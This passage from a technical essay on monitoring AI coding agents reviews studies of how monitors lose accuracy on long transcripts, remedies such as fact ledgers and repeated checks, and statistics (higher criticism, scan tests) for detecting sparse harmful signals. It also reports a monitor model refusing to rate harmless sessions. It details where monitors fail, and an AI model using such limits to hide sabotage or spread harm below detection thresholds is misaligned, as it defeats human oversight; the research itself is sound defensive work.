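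The studies also used different models and prompts. Yang and colleagues asked seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations to look for suspicious behaviour in general. Martin and Roger used newer models and gave them guidance on legitimate activities not to flag.

### More steps, more chances of an early false alarm

A monitor can also become less accurate in longer sessions even if it doesn't read more text at a time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) measured how soon monitors detect a coding agent that has departed from its task. Language models generated the sessions, each 3 to 20 steps long, from 127 patterns of real security incidents. GPT-4.1-mini judged every step before the agent carried it out.

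Let r be the first harmful step and d the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful sessions in which d falls between r and r + 3. An alarm before r counts as a detection but not as an early one, because at that point nothing harmful has happened. Felicia and colleagues report these rates for the language model and for a set of 847 text-matching rules:

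| Monitor | 3–8 steps | 9–14 steps | 15–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Text-matching rules | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The language model's decline is unlikely to come from overlong input, because in these tests it received only the current step and the five before it, however long the session was. The text-matching rules have no attention mechanism that long input could dilute, and their rate fell by an even larger proportion.

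The measure itself is harder to satisfy in longer sessions. If the harm starts at step 3 of a six-step session, any alarm from then on comes within three steps, but in a 20-step session the alarm can come much later. A longer session also has more harmless steps before the harm, and each can set off an alarm too soon.

GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4% of the harmless sessions behind these figures. If a typical session has 12 steps and false alarms are independent, that is about 3.7% per step. Harmful sessions of 3 to 8 steps have about two harmless steps before the harm, so about 8% of them would have a premature alarm. Those of 15 to 20 steps have about eight, so about 27% would. By this rough calculation, the difference could account for most of the fall from 0.71 to 0.47, since the monitor detected only 62% of harmful sessions overall.

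It could also explain the effect of position in *StepShield*. The language model's rate was 0.68 when the harm began in the first quarter of the session and 0.49 when it began in the last quarter. No session had more than 20 steps, so this doesn't contradict the finding that harm is hardest to detect in the middle of a very long transcript.

The 0.47 also excludes sessions that the monitor missed entirely, so it is not a detection rate. Across all lengths, the monitor detected 62% of harmful sessions and the early intervention rate was 0.59, so about 37% of harmful sessions (0.59 × 0.62) got a timely alarm. On a separate set of 216 sessions, built from incident patterns that the researchers had not used in developing the monitors, about 85% of harmful sessions got a timely alarm, and the false-alarm rate was 5.6%. Felicia and colleagues report results by length only for the set on which the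 language model did worse.

### Large differences between models

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested whether monitors could detect when an AI service had revealed one customer's data to another. A single transcript may not show this, because a leaked address can look exactly like the customer's own. Xu therefore gave each monitor two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them, and a rule to block the response if the stated value differed between the runs.

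The sessions ran from 2 to 64 turns of tool calls and results, with the crucial value halfway through. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of harmless responses approved. Guessing would score 50%. Two of the seven models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, fell from near-perfect scores on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly, though no single model did.

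Losses that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, since Xu generally used about 80 sessions of each kind per test. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether misses or false alarms increased. The task was only to find two values and compare them, so the two models probably had trouble using the information in a long text, not judging what was harmful. Their results on short sessions didn't predict the losses, so an operator has to test the particular model at the lengths it will read.

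When Xu gave the monitors only one run, they stayed within half a percentage point of 50% at every length. Xu had designed the test so that a single run contained no evidence of a leak, so being better at reading long texts could not have helped.

Most of the models in Xu's test date from 2024 and 2025, and the three that Martin and Roger tested now have successors. Recent work on newer models has varied a different kind of length. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), researchers trained a version of Kimi-K2.6 and had it carry out hidden side tasks. Monitors generally did better on the longer of its successful runs. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly reports that monitors tended to do better when the agent wrote out more reasoning.

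These results are compatible with the losses on padded transcripts, because an agent that writes more about what it is doing gives the monitor more evidence, while unrelated sessions only add text to search. The researchers also did not add or remove text from the Kimi-K2.6 runs while keeping the side task fixed, so the runs differed in more than length. Newer models may still be harder to monitor overall. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of models.

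### How to test the effect of length

The simplest way to isolate the effect of length is to keep the harmful passage the same and change only the harmless text around it, as Martin and Roger did. A fuller test would combine several lengths with several positions for the harmful passage. It would also need harmless transcripts of every length, made from the same kind of material. Otherwise, a monitor that flags nearly all long transcripts would appear to detect harm very well.

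Scores on a scale are more useful than yes-or-no answers because they can separate two reasons a monitor may miss more harm in long transcripts. Its scores may fall for all long transcripts, which a lower threshold could correct, or they may no longer distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones, which no threshold can fix. Yes-or-no answers don't separate these cases unless the tester also measures false alarms at each length. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors give each transcript a probability, and the researchers set the threshold at which 5% of harmless transcripts raise an alarm. Setting it separately for each length would show how much worse the monitor had become at distinguishing harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

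Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless transcripts. If a monitor raises no alarm on 20 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 transcripts with no alarms, so a test at six transcript lengths would need about 900. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes a set of 550 harmless transcripts paired with 550 attacks, matched for task, format and the model that produced them. The matching prevents a monitor from scoring well just by recognising the style of the attack transcripts.

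Padding has its own weaknesses. The added sessions are unrelated to the attack, whereas earlier steps in a real transcript may explain a later one or make it suspicious. A malicious command attached to an ordinary one may also look out of place and be easier to find than a real harmful step. Martin and Roger tested only attacks that occupy a short part of the transcript. They expect harm spread over the whole session to be harder to detect, and the split transfers in *Paranoid Monitors* give some support for that.

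A transcript can be long because it has many steps or because a few steps have very large outputs, and the two may be difficult in different ways. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents succeeded less often at tasks as the number of steps that depended on one another grew. Adding filler lowered success overall but did not make that decline steeper. If the same is true of monitors, padding a transcript with unrelated text may not reproduce the difficulty of following a long chain of connected actions.

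The choice of attacks can affect a monitor's miss rate as much as transcript length does. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the attacks were generated. A miss rate from one set of artificial attacks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in real use, though comparing miss rates at different transcript lengths within that set can still be informative.

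A monitor's alarm may also never reach a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how many of those attacks later filters pass on to human reviewers. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the next filter passes on 90% of those, reviewers see 81% of the attacks.

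### Remedies and their evidence

*Back to Basics* (2026) describes four ways a monitor can fail: it may miss the harmful action, detect only part of an attack spread over several steps, describe the harm but accept an innocent explanation for it, or identify the attack but still give it too low a score. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another.

Letting the model reason for longer usually helped in Martin and Roger's tests. But Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking allowance when given one, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from more reasoning on firewall attacks preceded by harmless text. In *StepShield*'s short sessions, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step raised detection only from 62% to 64% and took nearly three times as long. Extended thinking helped much more when the attack was in the middle of a long transcript, perhaps because the model first has to find the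 relevant passage.

Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions after every tool call. They had noticed that the models could identify an attached command if the transcript stopped just after it. The reminders improved detection of these obvious commands but did not help with the subtler firewall attacks when there were 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. A reminder may make a monitor more likely to notice a suspicious command, but it doesn't help the monitor judge an action that looks legitimate.

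Another remedy is to run the monitor several times as the session proceeds, each time on everything up to that point. A harmful action then comes near the end of the text in at least one check. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks could improve detection. However, they also quickly increase the amount of text to process. For a session of 500 steps averaging 1,000 tokens, checking after every step means reading about 125 million tokens, or 250 times the length of the transcript, while checking after every 50 steps means reading 2.75 million, or 5.5 times the length. Storing the computations for the text that the checks share can reduce the computation needed.

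Each check also adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten checks with a 2% false-alarm rate each could flag up to 20% of harmless sessions, though probably fewer, because the checks reread much of the same text. To keep the rate for the whole session at 2%, the operator would need a stricter threshold for each check, which would reduce the gain in detection.

Showing the monitor less text is cheaper, and in *StepShield* it made only a small difference to GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate. The rate was 0.52 when the monitor saw only the current step, 0.56 when it also saw the previous three, 0.59 with the previous five, and 0.55 with the whole history. Each rate comes from about 400 detected sessions and is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the advantage of five steps over the whole history could be chance. The whole history was never more than 19 earlier steps, and the results might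 be quite different with hundreds.

A short lookback also removes evidence. A monitor given only the previous five steps cannot connect a password copied at the start of a session with a scheduled job created hours later. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports a related effect in agents themselves, whose success fell faster with task length when the researchers cut down the context.

Yang and colleagues tried to shorten the text without losing the relevant facts. One model reads the full transcript and writes a ledger, a structured list of relevant events such as who was supposed to receive money and who did. A second model reads only the ledger and rates the session. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this raised the suspicion gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about zero to more than 1.5 for most of the violations. Detection of the forbidden-budget payments improved for all seven models,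 but the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex violations.

The ledger also reduced refusals. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to rate any split-transfer session of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently treating the question as a request for help with money laundering. It refused 80% to 87% of longer sessions, so length did not cause the refusals. The neutral request to extract facts from a log avoided the problem. But some ledgers were so neutral that the second model did not recognise the split payments as suspicious.

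It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from separating the facts from the judgment. Yang and colleagues told the first model what to look for, using a different extraction prompt for each kind of violation, but gave the ordinary monitor only a general instruction. Xu's results suggest that specific instructions can make a large difference even in short texts. In a test where some responses contained the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type in place of an address, adding one instruction to check for this error raised average balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. A fairer test of the ledger would give the ordinary monitor the same specific instructions.

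An operator also doesn't know in advance which violation a transcript contains, so every session needs all four ledgers. That means four verdicts per session and more chances of a false alarm. The first model still has to read the whole transcript, and the second cannot recover anything the first leaves out of the ledger. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studied dialogue rather than monitors, found that models lost track of a changing state within about 20 turns when they had the full history, but stayed accurate over 100 turns when they had a summary of the state. That summary had been verified, whereas a ledger written by a language model may contain mistakes.

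Training a monitor on long transcripts has so far given narrow improvements. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on texts of 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks. The model became much better at finding similar attached commands, but its improvement on the firewall attacks was not statistically significant. Another set contained artificial records instead of agent transcripts, such as a company's spending approvals with rules about which employees needed permission for which purchases. Training on these helped slightly with the attached commands and made the model worse at detecting the firewall attacks. Making the records more varied did not help. Martin and Roger conclude that models could do better on long transcripts than they do now, but that neither training set would be adequate for a monitor in real use.

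## How strong must a few scattered tokens be to be detected?

A monitor that takes the highest score can catch one harmful token if that token scores well above everything else. But harm can also be spread over, say, a hundred scattered tokens that each score somewhat higher than usual, with none high enough to stand out. Adding up all the scores misses these tokens because their combined increase is small compared with the random variation in the other tokens' scores. The highest score may well belong to a harmless token. Statisticians have worked out how weak such a signal can be before every possible test fails.

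### The sparse mixture model

Suppose, as before, that a harmless transcript yields n independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful transcript, a small fraction of the scores, at random positions, come from a normal distribution with mean μ instead. The operator doesn't know the fraction, the positions, or μ, and only has to decide whether any scores are shifted.

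According to Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin independently worked out when this is possible. The test that made the model widely known came from Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. They describe rarity and strength with two numbers, b and r:

fraction of shifted scores = n^(−b), and μ = √(2r ln n).

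The number of shifted scores is then n^(1−b). In a transcript of a million tokens, b = 1/2 means a thousand shifted tokens and b = 1 means one. When r = 1, the shift is √(2 ln n), or about 5.3 for a million tokens, which is roughly as high as harmless scores get. Detection is difficult when b is between 1/2 and 1 and r is below 1, because the shifted tokens are too few to move the average noticeably and their scores are too low to stand out clearly above the highest harmless ones.

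### The detection boundary

For each b there is a critical value of r, called the detection boundary:

r = b − 1/2, for b between 1/2 and 3/4;

r = (1 − √(1−b))², for b between 3/4 and 1.

If r is above the boundary, the best test's false-alarm rate and miss rate both go to zero as n grows. If r is below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test. An operator could do as well by ignoring the scores and flagging 5% of transcripts at random, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%.

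The formula comes from counting high scores. Suppose the operator counts the scores above a cut-off of √(2c ln n), where c is between r and 1. Leaving out factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, about n^(1−c) harmless scores exceed the cut-off, and that number varies by chance by about its square root, n^((1−c)/2). About n^(1−b−(√c−√r)²) of the shifted scores exceed it too. They are noticeable if they outnumber the chance variation, which requires

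1 − b − (√c − √r)² > (1 − c)/2.

If r is below 1/4, the best choice is c = 4r, which puts the cut-off at twice the shift. The condition then becomes r > b − 1/2, the first part of the boundary. Although shifted scores are most common around the shift, a higher cut-off works better because harmless scores thin out faster further up, so shifted scores make up a larger share of those above the cut-off. If r is 1/4 or more, twice the shift reaches or passes the top of the range of harmless scores. Raising the cut-off beyond that range only loses shifted scores, so the best choice is c = 1, which gives the second part of the boundary.

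Counting therefore works above the boundary, but that doesn't rule out a cleverer test below it. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, give an argument that covers all tests. Let f be the distribution of one score from a harmless transcript and g the distribution of one score from a harmful transcript, where most scores are still harmless. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

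H² = ∫ (√f − √g)²,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. For whole lists of n independent scores, the corresponding distance H_n² satisfies

1 − H_n²/2 = (1 − H²/2)^n.

Below the boundary, H² shrinks faster than 1/n, so the right-hand side goes to 1 and H_n² goes to zero. Lists from harmful transcripts then have almost the same distribution as lists from harmless ones. A test is a rule for which lists raise an alarm, so any test will raise alarms almost equally often in both cases.

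The limit applies to any method of detecting harm from a given set of scores. A better probe or a more capable language model could still detect the same harm by giving the harmful tokens higher scores.

### Higher criticism

The best test for a particular b and r compares how probable the scores are with and without the shifted tokens, but it requires knowing b and r, and a wrong guess can make it fail. Higher criticism doesn't require knowing either number, and Donoho and Jin proved that it succeeds everywhere above the boundary.

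The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students in 1976 about a young psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the expected number, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level up to some limit and take the largest excess. If p_(i) is the i-th smallest of n p-values, the statistic is

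HC = max_i √n (i/n − p_(i)) / √(p_(i)(1 − p_(i))).

Suppose that a transcript has ten steps, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.93. The Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, so no single step is significant. For the lower half of the list, the calculation runs as follows:

| i | p_(i) | Share of steps at or below p_(i) | Excess in standard deviations |
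|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5.08 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.38 |

The higher criticism score is 5.08 because four of the ten steps have p-values of 0.05 or less, compared with an average of 0.5 steps expected by chance. Ten independent harmless steps would produce a score this high less than 5% of the time, so the transcript as a whole is suspicious at the 5% level, although no single step is.

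Most of that remaining chance comes from the smallest p-value. A single step with a p-value of 0.0036 or less would push the score above 5 on its own, and about one in 28 harmless ten-step lists contains such a step. Donoho and Jin found that very small p-values that arise by chance also dominate the statistic in longer lists. They recommend a version that leaves out p-values below 1/n, which loses no detection power in the limit of long lists because the evidence for a faint signal isn't in the smallest p-values.

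### When the maximum does just as well

The maximum's detection boundary is (1 − √(1−b))² for every b between 1/2 and 1. When b is at least 3/4, this is also the best possible boundary, so higher criticism has no advantage in the limit. A b of at least 3/4 means at most n^(1/4) harmful tokens, or about 32 in a million. Between about 32 and 1,000 harmful tokens in a million, higher criticism can detect shifts that the maximum cannot.

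The three settings changed from "private" to "public" in the earlier example are well inside the range where the two methods perform equally well. A single bad command is too, if the monitor gives each command one score. An operator mainly worried about such cases has little reason to replace the maximum.

Methods that control the false discovery rate have the same detection boundary as the maximum when used only to test whether a transcript contains anything harmful. To keep false alarms below about 5% of all alarms, such a method accepts a cut-off only if about 20 times as many scores exceed it as would by chance. Higher criticism requires only that the excess be large compared with chance variation. If chance would put 400 scores above a cut-off, give or take 20, 500 scores are strong evidence that the transcript contains something harmful. But most of those 500 would be harmless, so a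 method that must produce a mostly correct list cannot use that cut-off.

Fisher's method, a standard test that combines all the p-values by adding up their logarithms, does worse still. Donoho and Jin proved that it fails throughout the sparse range with shifts of up to √(2 ln n), for much the same reason as the mean.

### An example with a million tokens

For a transcript of a million tokens, the formulas give the following shifts, in standard deviations of a harmless score. The columns for the best test and the maximum use asymptotic formulas, which describe the limit as n grows with b and r fixed. The next column gives the shift that moves a plain sum of the scores by three of its own standard deviations. The last column is calculated directly for a million tokens, with the threshold set at 5.6 so that 1% of harmless transcripts raise an alarm.

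| Harmful tokens | Best possible test (limit) | Maximum (limit) | Plain sum, three standard deviations | Maximum, to catch 90% at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3,000 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 300 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.2 | 30 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10 | 3.2 |

Summing the scores is impractical for detecting a hundred tokens or fewer. The sum of a million scores has a standard deviation of 1,000, so a hundred tokens would each have to add 30 to move it by three standard deviations. The choice between the maximum and the best possible test matters much less, since the maximum requires each of the hundred tokens to be only 0.08 stronger.

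The last column shows how optimistic the asymptotic figures are. Ten tokens shifted by 3.1 are on the boundary, but a test on the maximum score would catch them only about 7% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. Donoho and Jin give a more extreme example, with √n shifted scores and r = 0.05, which is detectable in theory. At n = 1,000,000, the expected excess at the theoretically best cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations, below their rough threshold of 2.29 for higher criticism. At ten billion scores, the excess is still only 2.29, and the threshold has risen to 2.50.

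Higher criticism clearly outperforms the sum and the maximum at this length when the harmful tokens are more numerous. One of Donoho and Jin's simulations used a million scores, with a thousand of them shifted by 2.04. In a harmless transcript, about 337 scores would exceed 3.4, with a standard deviation of about 18. The shifted tokens add about 87, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. For the version of higher criticism that leaves out the smallest p-values, Donoho and Jin's approximation gives a threshold of about 4.3 at a 1% false-alarm rate. The excess above 3.4 alone would raise an alarm about two times in three. At the same false-alarm rate, the sum would detect the shift about 39% of the time and the maximum about 17%.

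The alarm would be correct, but the operator could not tell from it which tokens were harmful, because about four fifths of the roughly 424 tokens above the cut-off would be harmless.

### Watermarks in edited text

Two lines of research have applied these ideas to text from language models. In one, the scores come from a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise a model's output.

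*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies the Gumbel-max watermark. At each position, the key and the few preceding tokens determine a number between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. The model's choice depends partly on these numbers and favours high ones, without changing how often it uses each token overall. A verifier with the key can recompute the number for each token in a finished text. In text written by a person, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one minus the number is a p-value. The numbers tend to be higher in watermarked text.

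Existing detectors add up a function of these numbers. Li and colleagues tested them on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with and without edits, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without edits, 87.8% of watermarked texts were detected. This fell to 64.7% when a random 5% of tokens were replaced with synonyms, and to 30.2% when the replaced 5% were the tokens with the strongest signals. Each edit affects more than one token's signal, because the numbers for the next few tokens also depend on the token that changed.

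These texts were still mostly watermarked, so the losses don't show what happens when the signal is rare. Li and colleagues analyze that case theoretically. In a text of n tokens, they let the fraction that still carry the watermark shrink as n^(−p), and the probability that the model picks anything but its most likely token shrink as n^(−q). A larger q makes each surviving token less informative, because the watermark has little influence when the model is almost certain of its next word. In the limit of long texts, reliable detection is possible when q + 2p is below 1 and impossible when it is above 1. Almost any detector that adds up scores works only when q + p is below 1/2.

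As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 tokens in a 10,000-token text still carry the watermark, so p = 0.25, and the model picks a token other than its most likely one about 2.5% of the time, so q = 0.4. The watermark is then detectable, because q + 2p = 0.9 is within the detectable range, but a sum can't detect it, because q + p = 0.65 is too high.

Li and colleagues also constructed a test that reaches the better boundary even when p and q are unknown. It measures how far the distribution of p-values departs from an even spread at the cut-off where the departure is greatest, ignoring the most extreme p-values. Higher criticism is a special case. On the edited texts, the new test detected more than the sum did, especially when the edits had removed the strongest signals.

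No test can detect a watermark that survives in fewer than about √n tokens, whereas in the normal model a single token is enough if its score is high enough. This is because each token can provide only limited evidence of a watermark. A very high number is more likely in watermarked text than in human text by at most a factor equal to the vocabulary size. The evidence from a harmful step need not have such a limit, since a command that deletes the backups may be thousands of times more common in sabotage than in ordinary work.

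*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares detecting a watermark with locating it. In its analysis, the number of rare words available to the language model grows as n^a, which approximates the larger vocabularies of successive models. Detection is possible when p + q and 2p + q − a are both below 1. Locating even one surviving token, with the share of wrong picks going to zero, requires p < a and p + q < 1, which is a smaller range. With a fixed vocabulary (a = 0), the verifier cannot reliably locate any surviving token, although detection may still be possible. Finding nearly all surviving tokens while keeping wrong picks rare is impossible for all values of p, q and a that the paper considers. These limits on locating a watermark assume that the verifier judges each token by its own score, without using its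 neighbours.

### Finding a few edited sentences

Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, used higher criticism to test whether a person had changed or added a few sentences in an article by ChatGPT. This problem is much like finding a few odd steps in a long session.

Their method scores each sentence by its log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the words. With p(t_i) as the probability the model gives to token t_i after the ones before it, the score of a sentence of k tokens is

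−(1/k) Σ log₂ p(t_i).

Sentences written by people tend to score higher than sentences written by ChatGPT. Kashtan and Kipnis turned each score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of ChatGPT sentences of the same length, because longer sentences are easier to predict. They then computed higher criticism over all the sentences in the article.

The artificial tests used machine-written news articles, abstracts and encyclopedia introductions with human-written sentences inserted. The method had some ability to detect the insertions even when they made up 10% of a 50-sentence article. On longer encyclopedia articles, it was more accurate than using the smallest p-value alone and than a classifier trained on numerical summaries of whole articles.

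They also had an editor revise 18 short biographies written by ChatGPT. Using probabilities from the language model Phi2, higher criticism flagged 12 of the 18 edited versions and 3 of the 18 originals at the 5% level. With the older GPT2, it flagged 6 edited versions and no originals. Every edited version scored higher than its original, including those that were not flagged.

The p-values of the originals also suggest that the null distribution was slightly wrong. With GPT2, 6 of the 18 were above 0.9, compared with about 2 expected by chance. With Phi2, 3 were below 0.05, compared with about 1 expected by chance. Kashtan and Kipnis expect better accuracy from a threshold set on whole unedited articles.

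The smallest p-value was never significant after a Bonferroni correction, but this is only weak evidence against the maximum as a method. For most sentence lengths, there were only about a hundred ChatGPT sentences to compare with, so no p-value could be much below 0.01. When testing 60 sentences, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.001.

These edits were also not very rare. Between 10% and 29% of the sentences in each biography had changed, and in 17 of the 18 biographies the number of changed sentences was more than the square root of the total. Higher criticism has an advantage over a sum when the number is below that square root. The study is good evidence that the method can work on real text with imperfect scores, but not that it could find one bad step among 500.

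### Known and unknown null distributions

In watermark detection, the null distribution is known because the secret key guarantees that the p-values in human text are uniform, whereas the operator of a transcript monitor has to estimate it from harmless transcripts. Cai and Wu's proof that higher criticism is optimal also assumes a known null distribution.

With a million scores, the operator needs a very accurate estimate of how harmless scores are distributed. Suppose that a harmless transcript has 20% more scores above 3.4 than the operator expects, perhaps because it contains an unusual kind of code. The count rises by 67, or 3.7 standard deviations, which is nearly as much as the thousand harmful tokens added in the earlier example. Errors matter even more at lower cut-offs. At the middle of the distribution, the expected count is 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so a 1% error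 produces an excess of ten standard deviations. Higher criticism would then flag the transcript although nothing in it was harmful.

The maximum is much less fragile than higher criticism when harmless tokens score high more often than expected. If 20% more of them score above the threshold of 5.6, the false-alarm rate for the transcript rises from 1% to about 1.2%. But the operator has to know how often harmless tokens score above 5.6, which is hard to estimate because it happens about once in a hundred million tokens. Higher criticism can use more common scores.

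An operator can limit false alarms from higher criticism by computing it on many complete harmless transcripts and setting the threshold from the results, as Kashtan and Kipnis recommend. This accounts for ordinary differences between transcripts, but it raises the threshold, perhaps enough to remove higher criticism's advantage over the maximum.

### Dependent scores

The theory also assumes that token scores are independent, which they are not. Even watermark scores are not fully independent, because they use pseudorandom numbers that depend on the preceding words. A repeated phrase therefore produces the same numbers again, a problem that *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) addresses.

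Hall and Jin (2008) report in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* that dependence between scores has little effect on higher criticism if it fades quickly with distance. If long stretches of scores rise and fall together, the test behaves as though each stretch contained a single score. A million tokens in stretches of 50 would then count as only 20,000 scores, and the test would need about 50 times as many harmful tokens to perform as well as it would with independent scores.

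Suppose, in the extreme case, that either all 50 tokens in a stretch exceed a cut-off or none do. The number of harmless scores above 3.4 would still average 337, but its standard deviation would rise from 18 to about 130. The 87 extra scores in the example would then be too few to distinguish from chance variation.

Hall and Jin found that the maximum is less sensitive than higher criticism when scores are independent but more robust to dependence. When dependence is so strong that harmless scores change very little from one token to the next, a sudden jump is suspicious even if the score itself is ordinary, so a test of the differences between neighbouring scores can be very powerful. This test requires knowing how far the dependence extends, and it seems unlikely to work well on transcripts, where scores probably jump whenever a command ends and its output begins.

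Statisticians have adapted higher criticism to correlated scores. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) uses the correlations to transform the scores before computing the statistic. *Higher Criticism Tuned Regression For Weak And Sparse Signals* (2020) describes another variant, generalized higher criticism, which leaves the scores untransformed. Transforming the scores requires a reliable estimate of the correlations, which would be hard to get for text that switches between code, logs and prose.

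All of this concerns dependence among harmless scores when the harmful tokens are scattered at random. If the harmful tokens are adjacent, a test can use that too.

### Scores that are not normal

Cai and Wu extended the theory to many other distributions. The boundary depends on how much more likely a harmful token is than a harmless one to get a high score, and higher criticism still reaches this boundary under mild conditions. If the shift varies among harmful tokens, only the largest shifts affect the boundary, provided they are not too rare.

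The shape of the distribution can change the numbers a great deal. Probe scores may well have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. If the probability of a high score falls off exponentially, as e^(−x), Cai and Wu's formula puts the boundary at a shift of (2b − 1) ln n. The maximum needs a shift of b ln n. For a million tokens, the limits are:

| Harmful tokens | Higher criticism | Maximum |
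|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

With such scores, higher criticism has an advantage whenever there is more than one harmful token, and with a hundred it can detect a shift half as large. This is probably the best argument for trying it on transcripts. If the operator can estimate the null distribution accurately enough, the benefit would be larger than the normal model suggests.

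Scores can also differ in how much evidence they carry, since a step of three tokens provides less evidence than a step of three thousand. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, proved that ordinary higher criticism is not optimal in such cases. The remedy is to compute it only on items with at least a minimum amount of data, repeat this for several minimums, and take the highest result. Kotekal points to an earlier loss, when a method reduces each item to one number. A probe reduces thousands of activations to one score, and the detection boundary may be worse for these scores than for the activations themselves.

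### Use on agent transcripts

Nobody appears to have published a test of higher criticism on agent transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends summary counts, searches for particular phrases, ready-made classifiers and language models for exploring transcripts automatically. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) may be the closest related work. It uses the theory of sparse mixtures to study when an auditor can tell that a model has seen test questions during training.

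Higher criticism would require very little extra computation, since a probe already produces the token scores and they only need to be sorted and counted. A fair test would compare it with the maximum token score and a rolling window on the same transcripts, with every threshold set on complete harmless transcripts of similar length.

Scoring steps may be more practical than scoring tokens. A session of 500 steps has far fewer scores, and they probably depend on one another less than those of neighbouring tokens do. Errors in the null distribution also matter less. If all 500 steps are harmless, about 25 should have p-values below 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a 20% error in the expected count is only about one standard deviation. The invented monitor's 10,000 harmless steps would be enough to estimate the p-values that higher criticism uses.

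For 500 steps, higher criticism beats the maximum when there are about 5 to 22 harmful steps. Harm spread over many steps, such as the copied password, the networking tool and the nightly job, falls in this range if the agent leaves enough such traces. With ten harmful steps and normal scores, however, the detection limits are close, at a shift of 1.3 for higher criticism and 1.4 for the maximum. If each step looks entirely innocent by itself, its score isn't shifted, and combining the scores can't help.

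## What is gained when the harmful tokens are adjacent?

A harmful command or message usually takes up a run of neighbouring tokens. A monitor can add up the scores along the run, which lets it detect a much weaker signal than if the same tokens were scattered through the transcript.

In the same normal model as before, suppose that k neighbouring harmful tokens each score μ higher on average than harmless ones. Their sum is higher by kμ, and its standard deviation is √k. In standard deviations, the signal is therefore

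kμ/√k = √k μ.

Pooling the scores of k adjacent tokens multiplies the signal by √k. In the earlier example, a 40-token command uploads a user's files. If its tokens score only 1 above normal on average, they may not stand out individually, because about one harmless token in six scores above 1. But their standardised sum averages 6.3, and fewer than one harmless 40-token window in a billion would score that high.

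The monitor doesn't know where the run begins or ends, so the *scan statistic* tries every window and takes the largest standardised sum:

M = max_(i≤j) (z_i + … + z_j)/√(j − i + 1).

Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, worked out how strong a run must be for this test to find it. In the limit of long transcripts, the scan needs a shift of √(2 ln n / k) per token, while the best possible test needs √(2 ln(n/k) / k). For a million tokens, the limits are:

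| Harmful tokens | Scattered, best possible test | Adjacent, plain scan | Adjacent, best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

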